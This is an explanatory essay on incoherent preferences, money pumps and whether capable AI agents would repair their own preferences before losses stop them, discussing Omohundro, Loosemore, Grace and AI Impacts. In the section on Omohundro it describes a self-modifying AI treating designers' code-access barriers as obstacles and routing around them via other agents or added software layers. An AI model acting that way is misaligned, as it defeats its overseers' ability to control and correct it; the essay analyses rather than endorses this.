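# Whether incoherent agents repair themselves before incoherence stops them

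## Incoherent preferences, self-defeat and repair

In decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should guide choice, an agent (a person, company or AI system) has incoherent preferences when they conflict in such a way that it can lose something it values by acting on them and gain nothing in return. Philosophers and economists have studied such conflicts since the 1950s, mostly to settle what rationality requires. Writers on advanced AI have since asked how far an agent with large aims and incoherent preferences can get. It might squander its resources or undo its own plans, and never come near its aims. It might also notice the problem early and make its preferences coherent while it still has most of what it started with. Omohundro (2008) expected self-improving AI systems to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, but whether an agent does so depends on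 what it can notice, what it wants to change and how much time it has.

### Preferences and expected utility

To prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable, or more worth choosing. Economists have often identified preferences with choices, so that an agent prefers whatever it picks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. On this view, an agent's choices can look orderly while its motives conflict. The view also keeps innocent behaviour from counting as self-defeat. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) mentions a traveller who pays to get to Paris and then pays to get back. The traveller ends up back home with less money, but the airline has not exploited the traveller, who wanted a stay in Paris.

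Expected utility theory is the standard account of consistent preference under uncertainty. It gives each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks a gamble by the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

Here O₁, O₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, u(O₁) is the utility of O₁, and p₁ is its probability. Suppose someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. They would be just as happy with Bangkok for certain as with a gamble that gives a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 0.75. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that such utilities exist for an agent exactly when its preferences over gambles meet four requirements.

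Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it also finds C at least as good as A. Independence requires that if the agent prefers one gamble to another, it still prefers it when both are given the same added chance of the same third outcome. Continuity, the remaining requirement, means roughly that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small the chance.

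The simplest way to violate transitivity is to have circular preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives an example with pizza. An agent prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. It is about to receive a slice of mushroom when a seller offers to swap it for pineapple for one cent, and the agent pays. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and the onion for mushroom, both for free, and the agent accepts each time. The agent is again due to receive mushroom but has one cent less, and its preferences allow the seller to start again. A money pump is a series of trades like this, in which the agent accepts every trade and ends up with what it had at the start minus a payment.

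The cent can stand for anything the agent could have used elsewhere. Yudkowsky suggests time as an example. The agent loses time by moving slices in a circle, and nobody else gains it. So a money pump does not need someone trying to exploit the agent, or even a seller who profits.

Violations of independence are less obvious, and people commit them readily. Many would take $1 million for certain over a 90% chance of $5 million, yet would take a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both choices. If the utility of $0 is set at zero, the first choice requires u($1m) to exceed 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) to exceed 0.5 × u($1m), which is equivalent to 0.9 × u($5m) exceeding u($1m).

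Yudkowsky turns this into a loss of two pennies. A switch stands at A, the certain million; its other setting, B, is the 90% gamble. A coin toss will decide whether the agent gets to play at all. Before the toss the agent faces a 50% chance of $1 million against a 45% chance of $5 million, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin comes up in its favour. Now it faces a certain million against a 90% chance of $5 million, and it pays another penny to move the switch back. Had the coin gone the other way, it would have spent one penny on a game it never played. Leaving the switch alone would have been better in either event. (Whether the underlying preferences are irrational remains in dispute. Some decision theorists think the prospect of regretting a lost certain million is a perfectly good reason to treat the two choices differently.)

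### Four things called incoherence

Writers use the word "incoherence" for at least four conditions, and an agent would need different remedies for them.

The pizza case is an example of cyclic preferences. The conflict is within one ranking at one time, and no set of scores for the three toppings can fit that ranking.

An agent without circular preferences among pizzas may still value the same goods at different rates in different settings. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, a loss of three apples, because she bought two oranges at four apples each and sold them for two and three. In Grace's version, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning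 classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. The user pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. The rates have to be inconsistent by the agent's own standards, though. An agent that really does care more about red balls on Tuesdays can pay more for them on Tuesdays, and Grace sees no obvious internal pressure for it to stop.

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences when its later self will want to depart from the plan that its present self thinks best. The stock example is Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens' island on his way home to Ithaca. He would most like to hear them sing while free and then sail on. But he predicts that once he hears them he will want to stay on the island for good, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and accepts the humiliation in order to get home. This is self-binding, which means restricting one's own future options so that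 a later self cannot overturn the present plan. Ulysses may have an orderly ranking of his options at each moment, but the rankings conflict across time. Changing plans after learning something new is different, because the earlier self would have endorsed the change had it known. An unbound Ulysses would give up Ithaca in a single choice, whereas the pizza agent makes a series of small payments that could alert it to the problem.

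Random error in carrying out a consistent aim is different from incoherent preferences. A bookkeeper who wants correct totals but sometimes mistypes a digit has nothing wrong with their preferences. More care or a second check might help, but revising the preferences would not. In 2026 Anthropic used "incoherence" for this kind of error, meaning the unpredictable rather than the systematic part of AI models' errors. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objected that a rock is extremely coherent by such a measure. This seems right, because steady output is little evidence of whether a system's aims conflict. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) used the word even more broadly, describing people as a "hot mess" of inconsistent, self-undermining behaviour whose objectives change over time. That description covers both conflicting aims and plain mistakes, but only conflicting aims are incoherent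 preferences.

It is less clear whether gaps in preference are incoherent. A person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. That violates completeness, but many philosophers see no fault in it. They think rationality governs the judgments an agent holds but does not require a judgment about every pair of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill its gaps without violating the other requirements. Johan Gustafsson, by contrast, argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that money pumps support completeness too.

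In an invented case, someone cannot rank a job in Lisbon against a job in Oslo, even when the Lisbon offer includes an extra $100. They might swap Lisbon with the extra $100 for Oslo, later swap Oslo for Lisbon without it, and end up $100 poorer. The pizza agent wants every trade it makes, but the job-seeker could just as well have refused either swap. Whether this gap in their preferences loses them money therefore depends on how they choose between options they cannot rank. It is probably safest to count a gap as incoherence only when the agent's way of choosing leads to such losses.

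### Waste and self-defeat

How much an inconsistency matters depends on what the agent is trying to do. An agent is more ambitious the more of the world its aims cover and the further ahead they reach. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a slightly wider notion, "broadly-scoped goals", which also includes goals that apply to many kinds of task or to unprecedented situations. Their example is the human desire for approval, which begins with local peers and can extend to strangers across the world or to later generations. At the unambitious end is the person who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them, an example from Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. The chess player may never run into most of their own inconsistencies. Someone with plans for the next century has many more occasions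 to work against themselves, and more to gain from stopping.

Many losses are merely wasteful. Suppose an agent with a million dollars goes round the pizza circle once a day and loses a cent each time. It loses $3.65 a year, which is too little to affect any large plan. If a seller automates the trade and runs it a million times a day, the same preferences cost the agent $10,000 a day, and its money runs out in a hundred days. The loss is larger only because the agent is offered the trades that expose its inconsistency more often.

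Conflict can also slow or stop an agent's progress without costing it money. Two people who take turns driving, and who want to go to different towns, cover less distance in any direction than either would alone. Grace adds the example of a company that cycles through three chief executives, expanding into textiles one week and cutting everything outside its central business the next. The car and the company may still get somewhere. But she also describes a couple who haven't left their driveway because one wants to go to the mountains, the other wants to go to the sea, and neither will give in.

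Self-defeat constrains an agent when its inconsistency keeps it from achieving its large aims. The couple are in that position while they quarrel, and Ulysses would be in it permanently if he landed. Humanity as a whole apparently is not. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that people sabotage themselves and still control the earth. That is good evidence that an agent can waste a lot of effort and remain powerful. It is weaker evidence about an agent whose rivals do not share its faults, since the people who run the world have mostly had to compete with other people.

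### Repair, correction and elimination

A repair is a change that removes an inconsistency from the agent's own preferences or from those it gives a successor. Grace imagines a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. After a repair, it might value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones. The pizza agent could repair its preferences by adopting any of six strict orderings of its toppings, and the money pump gives it no reason to pick one over another.

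Some changes only look like repairs. In another of Grace's examples, an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it is treating oranges and pears inconsistently and lowers oranges to the level of pears. It now likes oranges and pears equally, but its other preferences are unchanged, so it is as incoherent as before. A patch, by contrast, is a rule of choice that stops the losses but leaves the inconsistent preferences as they are. Looking ahead and refusing the seller's first offer would be a patch, although *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump aimed at agents that do look ahead.

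The disadvantages of incoherence can also make the world's agents more coherent without any agent repairing itself. Besides an agent reforming its own preferences, Grace names two possibilities. The people or processes that produce the agent may make it more coherent, or coherent competitors may gain an advantage over it. These three are easy to confuse, but they have quite different implications for whether self-defeat ever constrains an incoherent agent.

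Makers who correct an agent do so for their own purposes. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace writes, doubts that coherence adds much to the makers' existing motive to bring the agent's preferences into line with their own. This correction may make the agent consistent but also change what it wants, in which case its original aims have failed. The failure is even clearer when competitors eliminate incoherent agents. If incoherent firms go bankrupt and coherent ones take their customers, the average firm becomes more coherent, but the bankrupt firms were still defeated by their own incoherence.

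AI Impacts lists four conditions that must all hold for an agent to repair itself: it can detect the inconsistency, the realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority, the prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent, and it can change its own preferences. If these conditions are only partly met, the agent may still face coherence pressure, meaning an incentive of any strength to become more consistent. AI Impacts acknowledges that this pressure may be so weak that it often doesn't matter. Grace observes that people have lived with it for hundreds of thousands of years and are still incoherent.

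We therefore cannot predict much from an incentive to repair without knowing how quickly it works, which Grace treats as an empirical matter that will differ from system to system. In most cases the outcome depends on the loss rate and the repair time. The loss rate is the share of its resources that an agent loses to incoherence per unit of time. The repair time runs from the first loss to a finished repair, including the time the agent takes to notice that anything is wrong. Losses continue until the repair is finished, and at any point before then the agent may meet a choice like the one at the sirens' island, where a single conflict does damage that no later consistency can undo. The agent succeeds if it completes the repair before its accumulated losses, or one irreversible conflict, make its aims unachievable.

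## The argument that capable agents repair themselves early

A capable agent might examine itself, find that its preferences conflict, and remove the conflict before anyone offers it a bad trade. It would then begin its large projects with nearly all its original resources, and its incoherence would never hold it back. Stephen Omohundro, whose company Self-Aware Systems was trying to build self-improving AI, made the best-known argument along these lines in two talks and a paper in 2007 and 2008.

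### Omohundro's argument

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) described a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. The bird flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month, but gained no territory or extra offspring. In a world full of shiny bumpers, birds that ignored them would have outbred birds that attacked them, but this bird's ancestors had never met one. Omohundro concluded that evolution makes animals rational only in the situations that arise, and can leave any number of other irrationalities in place.

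Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, that competition is similarly limited because competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. Traders look for one another's inconsistencies and profit from them. Competing species exploit one another's mistakes, and natural selection then tends to remove those mistakes. An AI that examined its own structure could also look for all the weaknesses that no competitor was exploiting, and it would have an incentive to remove them if that was "not too expensive".

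Omohundro used "weakness" to mean anything that makes an agent use up resources for no benefit by its own standards. In one of his examples, an agent with circular preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago drives round and round, wasting time and fuel. The older theorems about expected utility start from axioms that a rational agent should accept. Omohundro deliberately started from losses instead, because it is hard to argue that a system with a complicated history will happen to obey those axioms, and easier to argue that it will lose resources if it doesn't.

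In numbered premises, the argument for early repair goes like this:

1. Whatever an agent wants to do, it needs resources, and with more of them it can nearly always do more.
2. An agent whose preferences violate the requirements of expected utility theory can spend resources and gain nothing by its own standards.
3. A sufficiently capable agent can examine its own design and change it.
4. Such an agent will consider all its possible weaknesses, including those that no competitor is exploiting.
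5. It has an incentive to remove each weakness it finds, unless removal is too expensive.
6. It will finish removing them before they have cost it much.

Premises 1 to 5 are Omohundro's. He concluded from them that self-improving systems of every design will converge on expected utility maximisation, but he did not estimate how long they would take to get near it. The conclusion that self-defeat never constrains a capable agent also requires premise 6.

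Omohundro had another reason to expect AI systems to clarify their goals, and it probably supports early repair more strongly than the threat of exploitation does. When people first build a system, its goals may be only implicit in an algorithm. If the system can reason about the future, it will infer that later versions of itself will also make changes. Those changes will serve its present goals only if it has made those goals clear. A program whose goals include playing both chess and checkers, for instance, has to settle how much each game matters before it redesigns itself to play them better. Clarifying goals therefore comes before every other improvement, whether or not anyone is trying to exploit the system.

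But the same reasoning gives the system a reason to go slowly. A change that subtly altered its goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. So Omohundro expected these systems to deliberate carefully and to study themselves in detail before changing anything. An agent with conflicting preferences has an extra difficulty, because it has to decide which of them to keep before it can write down its goals.

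The proviso about expense also limits how much repair is worthwhile. Omohundro proposed a general rule for how an efficient system divides its resources, the resource balance principle. If a slightly larger heart would do a body more good than the same amount of lung, the heart should grow and the lungs shrink until the two contribute equally at the margin. Similarly, an agent should keep looking for weaknesses only until its time would do more good elsewhere. The pizza agent that loses $3.65 a year would be foolish to spend $1,000 on repairing its preferences, since it would need 274 years to recover the money.

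An efficient agent would therefore remove the inconsistencies that cause large losses and keep those that cause small ones. This falls short of Omohundro's limit, but it is enough for the early-repair argument, because small losses don't stop an agent from achieving large aims. The agent does need to know which inconsistencies are which, and this can change, since circular preferences among pizzas cause only small losses until someone automates the trades.

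Omohundro was most confident that agents would be able to modify themselves. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted, and he doubted that designers could counteract the drive to self-modify for long. If they deny a system access to its own code, it will treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion against changing its code, it may build other agents to do the computations it cannot do itself, or add a new layer of software on top and change that. This is plausible for a system that already wants to modify itself and is good at getting around obstacles, but less relevant to a system that doesn't want to modify itself.

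### Loosemore's version

Richard Loosemore rejected Omohundro's picture of what AI systems would become, but he was even more confident than Omohundro that they would repair themselves. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he attacked stories in which machines follow benevolent instructions to terrible ends. In the title story, a superintelligent machine with the goal of maximising human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip, even though its programmers protest that they never meant this.

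Loosemore argued that such a machine must treat its own conclusions as beyond question, a rule he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. But an intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can fail, because many of its abstract concepts have no clear application in the world, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short for lack of time. Following the rule would therefore contradict what it knows about itself.

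Loosemore argued that the machine would "immediately detect" this contradiction and redesign itself as what he called a swarm relaxation system. In such a system, a great many weak constraints settle each decision together, so no single statement of a goal can override everything else. The machine would also secure the code that checks its plans against its programmers' intentions. He concluded that even the worst-designed machine of this type would end up safe.

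The contradiction here is between what the machine believes about its reasoning and how it reasons, so it isn't strictly a case of incoherent preferences. But the expected repair works the same way and has the same problems. If the machine's design prevents it from doubting its conclusions, it may also be unable to doubt that it should go ahead with the drip. It might instead conclude that its design is faulty and treat that as beyond question. Loosemore gives little reason to expect one outcome over the other.

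It is also unclear why the programmers' protest would change the machine's plans. The protest is excellent evidence that they didn't want the drip, but that matters only if the machine's goal is to do what they wanted. Loosemore quotes Yudkowsky's warning that people tend to imagine an AI as a ghost that reads through its own code and sets aside whatever it dislikes, when the ghost's likes and dislikes would also have to come from the code. Loosemore replied that no ghost is necessary, since one part of the program could check another. That is true if somebody writes the checking part and the machine gives it priority, but it doesn't follow from the machine's being intelligent.

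Loosemore thought his argument made Omohundro's analysis moot, because only a machine that believed in its own infallibility would pursue efficiency so single-mindedly. Omohundro also expected the repair to produce an agent that maximises expected utility, whereas Loosemore expected one in which explicit utilities play no pivotal role. But either kind of repair can prevent the damage only if the agent notices the flaw and finishes the redesign before it acts on the flaw in a way that matters. For example, a machine that needs a week to redesign itself but only a day to set up the dopamine drips will not be safe, even if it is certain to repair itself eventually.

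Neither of them offers much evidence about speed. Loosemore wrote that a machine of the kind he criticised would declare itself logically bankrupt on its first day. He also pointed out that nobody had built a general-purpose machine of that kind, as an argument against people who thought its dangerous behaviour inevitable. That point counts equally against his own forecast. Humans' slow progress toward coherence doesn't show that machines would be slow, either. Grace notes that well-designed computers have already done things that took people hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. How strongly an agent feels the pressure to reform depends on how difficult reform is for it, and reform may be much easier for a program that can edit itself than for a person.

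### What the argument leaves open

AI Impacts' four conditions for self-repair correspond fairly closely to Omohundro's premises. He assumed that the agent would detect its inconsistencies, since he supposed it would consider all its weaknesses. AI Impacts is more cautious about detection, because an inconsistency can be a logical relationship among all of an agent's preferences, which may be neither easy to access nor well defined. The condition about the size of the loss roughly matches his proviso about expense, and he argued at some length that the agent could change itself. He said least about motive, perhaps because it seems obvious.

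None of the four conditions includes a deadline. AI Impacts adds that an incentive for coherence may or may not change an agent at any particular time, so an agent could meet all four conditions and still repair itself too late.

Omohundro's comparison of evolution, markets and self-examination largely matches Grace's three routes to coherence: self-reform, correction by makers and competition. Only self-reform can deal with a weakness that has never caused anyone a loss. Omohundro may have underrated the pressure from rivals, however. *Agency and Coherence* points out that mindless matter exposes an agent's weaknesses only when the relevant situation happens to come up, whereas coherent agents look for those weaknesses because they can take an incoherent agent's resources. This gives an incoherent agent a better reason to examine itself early, but less time to do so. Much of this pressure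 is absent during training, since most AI models train without other agents that could profit from their mistakes.

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examine Omohundro's argument as one of five predictions. In *AI prediction case study 5*, they separate the claim that an AI of no special design could develop the drives he described from the claim that it very likely would. They accept the first claim because each step, including adopting a utility function, can make an AI better at what it was already trying to do. The second claim needs more support, and they test it by looking at people. Many people make no effort to become more rational, and some avoid it on principle. The Puritan John Cotton, for example, warned that learning and wit made people fitter to act for Satan.

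A reader of the case study replied that people face constraints an AI would not. Their careers are short, and learning takes up much of them. Someone who gives up some mental sharpness for pleasure may want sharpness only as a means to other things, much as people earn money to spend it. This seems fair. Human reluctance to reform is compatible with Omohundro's argument if reform takes humans a lot of time and effort, because he expected agents to remove weaknesses only when they had the resources to do so. That reluctance also makes humans poor evidence for the argument, although he cited the $8 billion self-improvement industry in its favour.

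### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to reform

Omohundro assumed that an agent which loses resources for nothing will want to stop. In a note to her 2021 essay, Grace doubts that a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, necessarily want to reform, although she guesses that such creatures often do in practice.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, however many apples and dollars it has. If it sells an apple for $1 and then buys one for $2, it has the same number of apples and one dollar less. It was indifferent to both trades, so by its own valuations, losing a dollar makes no difference. Repeating the trades shows that losing $1,000 makes no difference either. Losing an apple also makes no difference, because the agent can sell two apples for $1 each and spend the $2 on one apple.

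The two prices in fact connect every combination of apples and dollars to every other. Let s be the number of apples the agent sells at $1 and t the number it sells at $2, with negative numbers for purchases. If x is the resulting change in its apples and y the change in its dollars, then

x = −(s + t)  and  y = s + 2t

The agent can reach any x and y by choosing t = x + y and s = −2x − y. For example, to lose $100 and end up with the same number of apples, it sells a hundred apples at $1 and buys a hundred at $2. The two prices soon affect other goods as well. If the agent values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth two apples at the $1 price and one apple at the $2 price.

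The agent could repair itself by settling on $1.50 as the price of an apple, which would save it, say, $500 over its lifetime. It is implicitly indifferent between having an extra $500 and not having it, so the saving gives it no reason to accept the repair. It would also be indifferent to adopting a third price of $3 and losing another $500. It therefore seems to have as much reason to become less coherent as to become more coherent. Logic has a similar problem, since anyone who accepts a contradiction can derive any statement.

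An agent with circular preferences might infer that losing money is good, because the loss is equivalent to a series of exchanges that are each good. The pizza agent regards each swap as an improvement, perhaps worth two cents. After one trip round the circle, it has gained six cents by its own count and paid one cent. After a thousand trips, it counts a net profit of $50 but has $10 less than it started with. This is presumably why AI Impacts lists motivation as a separate condition.

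People don't usually reason this way. Someone who argues over a dollar at a market stall and ignores a dollar on a restaurant bill does not conclude that their savings are worthless. It is hard to say what stops people from drawing that conclusion, and whether the same thing would stop other incoherent agents.

#### Keeping the inconsistency in one place

An inconsistency in some of an agent's preferences can undermine others that look sound. Suppose an agent is indifferent to trading an apple for either $1 or $2 when it has $100 or more, but always values an apple at $1 when it has less. Starting with $99, it can sell an apple for $1, sell another for $2 now that it has $100, and then buy three apples at $1 each. It ends with $99 and one more apple, and it was indifferent about every trade. So it is indifferent to gaining an apple even when it has only $99, which contradicts its valuing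 an apple at $1.

The agent can contain the problem only by refusing some of the trades that would spread it across the boundary. People do something like this when they won't put a price on a friendship. They may spend money to help a friend but would not give up the friend for any amount, so confusion about prices can't make the friendship worthless.

This explains how an incoherent agent can avoid being indifferent between everything, but not why it would object to a money pump. The agent accepts every trade in a money pump, so the money it loses is always within the affected region. To object, it needs an aim outside that region which the money would serve. Suppose it wants to build a hospital and would not trade the hospital for any number of apples or dollars. It can see that a money pump would leave it unable to pay the builders. Its preference for a world with the hospital is intact,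 so it has a reason to stop the losses.

The reply therefore works for an agent that has a large aim it won't trade away and looks far enough ahead to see the aim in danger. This helps the early-repair argument, which most needs to cover ambitious agents. But the reply doesn't work for an ambitious agent that would sell even its hospital at inconsistent prices.

#### Preferences about preferences

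A smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. An agent might similarly want its preferences not to conflict, which would give it a reason to remove any conflict it found. People often seem to want this. Grace observes that they find conflicts among their preferences and try to resolve them.

Other agents need not share the wish to be coherent, and it is not obvious that they should. Someone about to take a job abroad may want to go and also want to stay near their parents, and they might think they would be a worse son or daughter if they stopped wanting to stay. A preference about preferences can favor keeping an inconsistency as well as removing it, so this reply only works for agents that happen to prefer coherence, and only if their other inconsistencies have not affected that preference. Makers may well give an AI system such a preference, because they would not want it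 to decide that all outcomes are equally good, but then the motive comes from its makers and not from intelligence alone.

Even an agent that wants to be coherent may not stop its losses. *One path to coherence* describes how an agent can satisfy the requirements of expected utility theory and go on losing resources as before, roughly by making its preferences depend on its circumstances. The pizza agent could decide that a mushroom slice it receives in place of an onion slice is different from, and better than, the mushroom slice it started with. Its preferences would no longer form a circle, but it would still willingly pay a cent a round.

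The agent is not losing anything by its new standards, but if it once hoped to use the money for something else, it has less and less to use. *One path to coherence* adds that agents which become coherent in ways that preserve their resources will tend to survive better, or at least control more of their environment. That may explain why most survivors end up with useful kinds of coherence, but it gives an agent that only wants to be coherent no reason to choose a useful kind.

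#### Judging the whole policy

Grace's main essay suggests a better motive. The software assistant in her gym example ends up paying $1 a week more than it had to, and for a worse membership, so its overall policy gives away $52 a year. Since it prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change the policy. If the policy comes from its preferences, Grace thinks the natural way to change it is to make those preferences more coherent.

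The apple argument does not apply here, even though the assistant found every step acceptable, because the assistant has better grounds for judging its policy bad than for judging it fine. It can see that the policy is bad by comparing just two outcomes, one with a better membership and more money and the other with a worse membership and less money. To conclude that the policy is fine, it has to link several comparisons and assume that a chain of acceptable steps leads to an acceptable result. That assumption is a form of transitivity, the requirement that agents with circular preferences violate.

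The agent with two prices for apples is in the same position. It may never have regarded $1,000 and nothing as equally good. It reaches that conclusion only by reasoning transitively from its prices, and it has no special reason to trust such reasoning over its preference for having the $1,000. Once it compares the outcomes directly, it has a reason to lose less and no matching reason to lose more. This seems to be the best answer to the apple argument.

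The argument assumes a lot about the agent. The agent must consider its policy as a whole, have a direct preference for whatever it is losing, and follow that preference when it conflicts with its reasoning about the separate steps. The pizza agent that adds up its improvements fails the last condition. However carefully it checks its sums, it will always conclude that it has gained, because it never counts the money it has left.

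Whether an agent fits these assumptions depends on what its preferences consist of, and Grace mentions several possibilities. The agent may have a stock of comparisons between pairs of things, which could easily include a comparison between more money and less. It may have only rules that match situations to actions. Such an agent makes the swap because a rule matches the situation to that action, and perhaps nothing in it treats the loss as bad. Or it may have fluctuating feelings about its options and rules about when to act on them, such as a rule against choosing out of selfishness. It could then dislike the loss but have a rule that keeps it from acting on that dislike. Grace thinks that what an incoherent creature does about its preferences will depend on its design, and that there may be little more to say in general.

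#### Whether a little more coherence is worth having

An agent that wants to stop its losses may be able to repair only some of its inconsistency. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* discusses a proof by the philosopher Julia Staffel that partial repair can help when the inconsistency is in degrees of belief. If a person's degrees of belief are incoherent, there is at least one way of moving them closer to coherence that is certain to make them more accurate and to reduce the person's exposure to bets that lose money whatever happens.

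Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and get $1 back whatever the weather. If they lower both figures to 55%, they lose 10 cents instead of 20. But the result shows only that some small change will help. The person could also become fully coherent by switching to 90% for rain and 10% for no rain, and if it stayed dry, they would be much further from the truth than before.

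A belief about the weather can be checked against the weather, whatever the believer wants, but preferences have no obvious equivalent standard. So only half of Staffel's answer has a natural counterpart for preferences, namely that a more coherent agent might be less exposed to sure losses. This will appeal only to an agent that already minds losing.

An incoherent agent may not mind avoidable losses very much. Armstrong and colleagues point out that an expected utility maximiser would find even small ones intolerable, but an agent that isn't yet a maximiser has no reason to. They note that people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but are fairly good at not losing money to the same trick repeatedly. An AI that was equally good at avoiding blatant exploitation would be under only weak pressure to become fully rational.

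To repair itself, the pizza agent must also give up one of its present preferences. If it breaks the circle by coming to prefer onion to mushroom, it will later pay to replace mushroom with onion, which by its present preferences means paying for a worse slice. If the circle costs only a cent a day, the agent could reasonably decide to leave its preferences alone.

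## Noticing the inconsistency

An agent cannot set out to repair its preferences until it knows something is wrong with them. Omohundro assumed that a capable agent would find its own weaknesses, while AI Impacts listed detection as a condition that might fail. The difficulty of detection depends mostly on how the agent represents its preferences. An agent with a written list of its choices can find a cycle in a fraction of a second. If its preferences follow from many interacting rules and beliefs, it may not find the conflict soon enough to help.

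### Searching a list

Suppose an agent has 1,000 options and a written record of which option it prefers in each pair. The record has 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 entries. To check it for circles, the agent can count how many options each one beats. If there are no circles, the best option beats 999 others, the next beats 998, and so on down to the worst, which beats none. If two options beat the same number, the preferences contain a circle. The pizza agent's preferences fail this test because each topping beats exactly one other.

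The tie can also be used to find the circle. Suppose P and Q beat equally many options and the agent prefers P to Q. Q is one of the options P beats, so Q must beat some option R that P does not beat. The agent therefore prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P.

The agent needs to read each entry only once to get the totals, so the time it takes grows in proportion to the list's length. A computer that reads a million entries a second would finish in half a second. Omohundro's assumption is safe for an agent like this.

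Now suppose the options are holidays that differ in 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a beach and whether the flight is direct. There are 2³⁰ possible holidays, or about a billion, and about 580 million billion pairs of them. No agent will list all those pairs, and even reading a finished list at a billion entries a second would take 18 years. Each extra feature doubles the number of holidays and roughly quadruples the number of pairs. An agent with plans for the next century has to consider far more than 30 features, so ambition makes inconsistencies harder to find as well as more damaging.

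An agent with this many options has to compare them by some rule, and it may be able to check the rule instead of the options. If it gives each feature a number of points and prefers the holiday with the higher total, its preferences can't be circular, because totals can be ranked from highest to lowest. Other sensible-looking rules do produce circles. Suppose someone compares jobs on pay, location and colleagues, and prefers whichever job wins on at least two of the three. From best to worst, the jobs rank A, B, C on pay, B, C, A on location, and C, A, B on colleagues. This person will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They could discover this by thinking about the rule for a few minutes, without looking at any real jobs. But they would have to know that this was their rule, and an agent whose choices come from many interacting habits may have no short rule to examine.

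An agent can also test its preferences by picking three options at random and checking whether its preferences among them are circular. If it had settled every pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples would be circular, and it would find one after about four tries. If its 1,000 options contained a single circular triple, it would need about 166 million tries on average. So even an agent with a billion options can quickly find common kinds of inconsistency, but it will probably miss rare ones. That is good enough for early repair if rare inconsistencies cause only rare and small losses, but not if one of them concerns a choice on which everything else depends.

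### Probabilities that cannot all be right

Conflicting probabilities can be as hard to find as conflicting preferences. The person who gave both rain and no rain a 60% chance would see the problem as soon as they compared the two numbers, but conflicts among more complicated statements are less obvious.

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, a 30% chance that their football match will be off, and a 60% chance that it will be dry or the match will be off (or both). None of these figures looks odd on its own, but together they are inconsistent. The 60% includes the 30% chance that the match is off, so the chance that it will be dry and the match will go ahead must be 30%. But an 80% chance of rain leaves only a 20% chance of dry weather.

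They will lose money if they make three trades that are each fair by their own figures. They pay 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is dry or the match is off, and sell for 30 cents a ticket worth $1 if the match is off. The trades cost them a net $1.10, and they get back at most $1 whatever happens.

In *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988), Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou begin with an abstract puzzle that uses the same three figures, which they took from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. They then ask how hard it is in general to check such figures for consistency. A set of probabilities is consistent if some assignment of probabilities to complete scenarios produces all of them. The football example has only four scenarios, because it has two facts that can each be true or false. With 30 facts there are again about a billion.

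They proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for a huge family of other problems that no one knows how to solve quickly in every case. It stays NP-complete even when each statement mentions at most two facts. Without probabilities, a computer can quickly check whether statements that short could all be true together, so the difficulty comes from adding probabilities.

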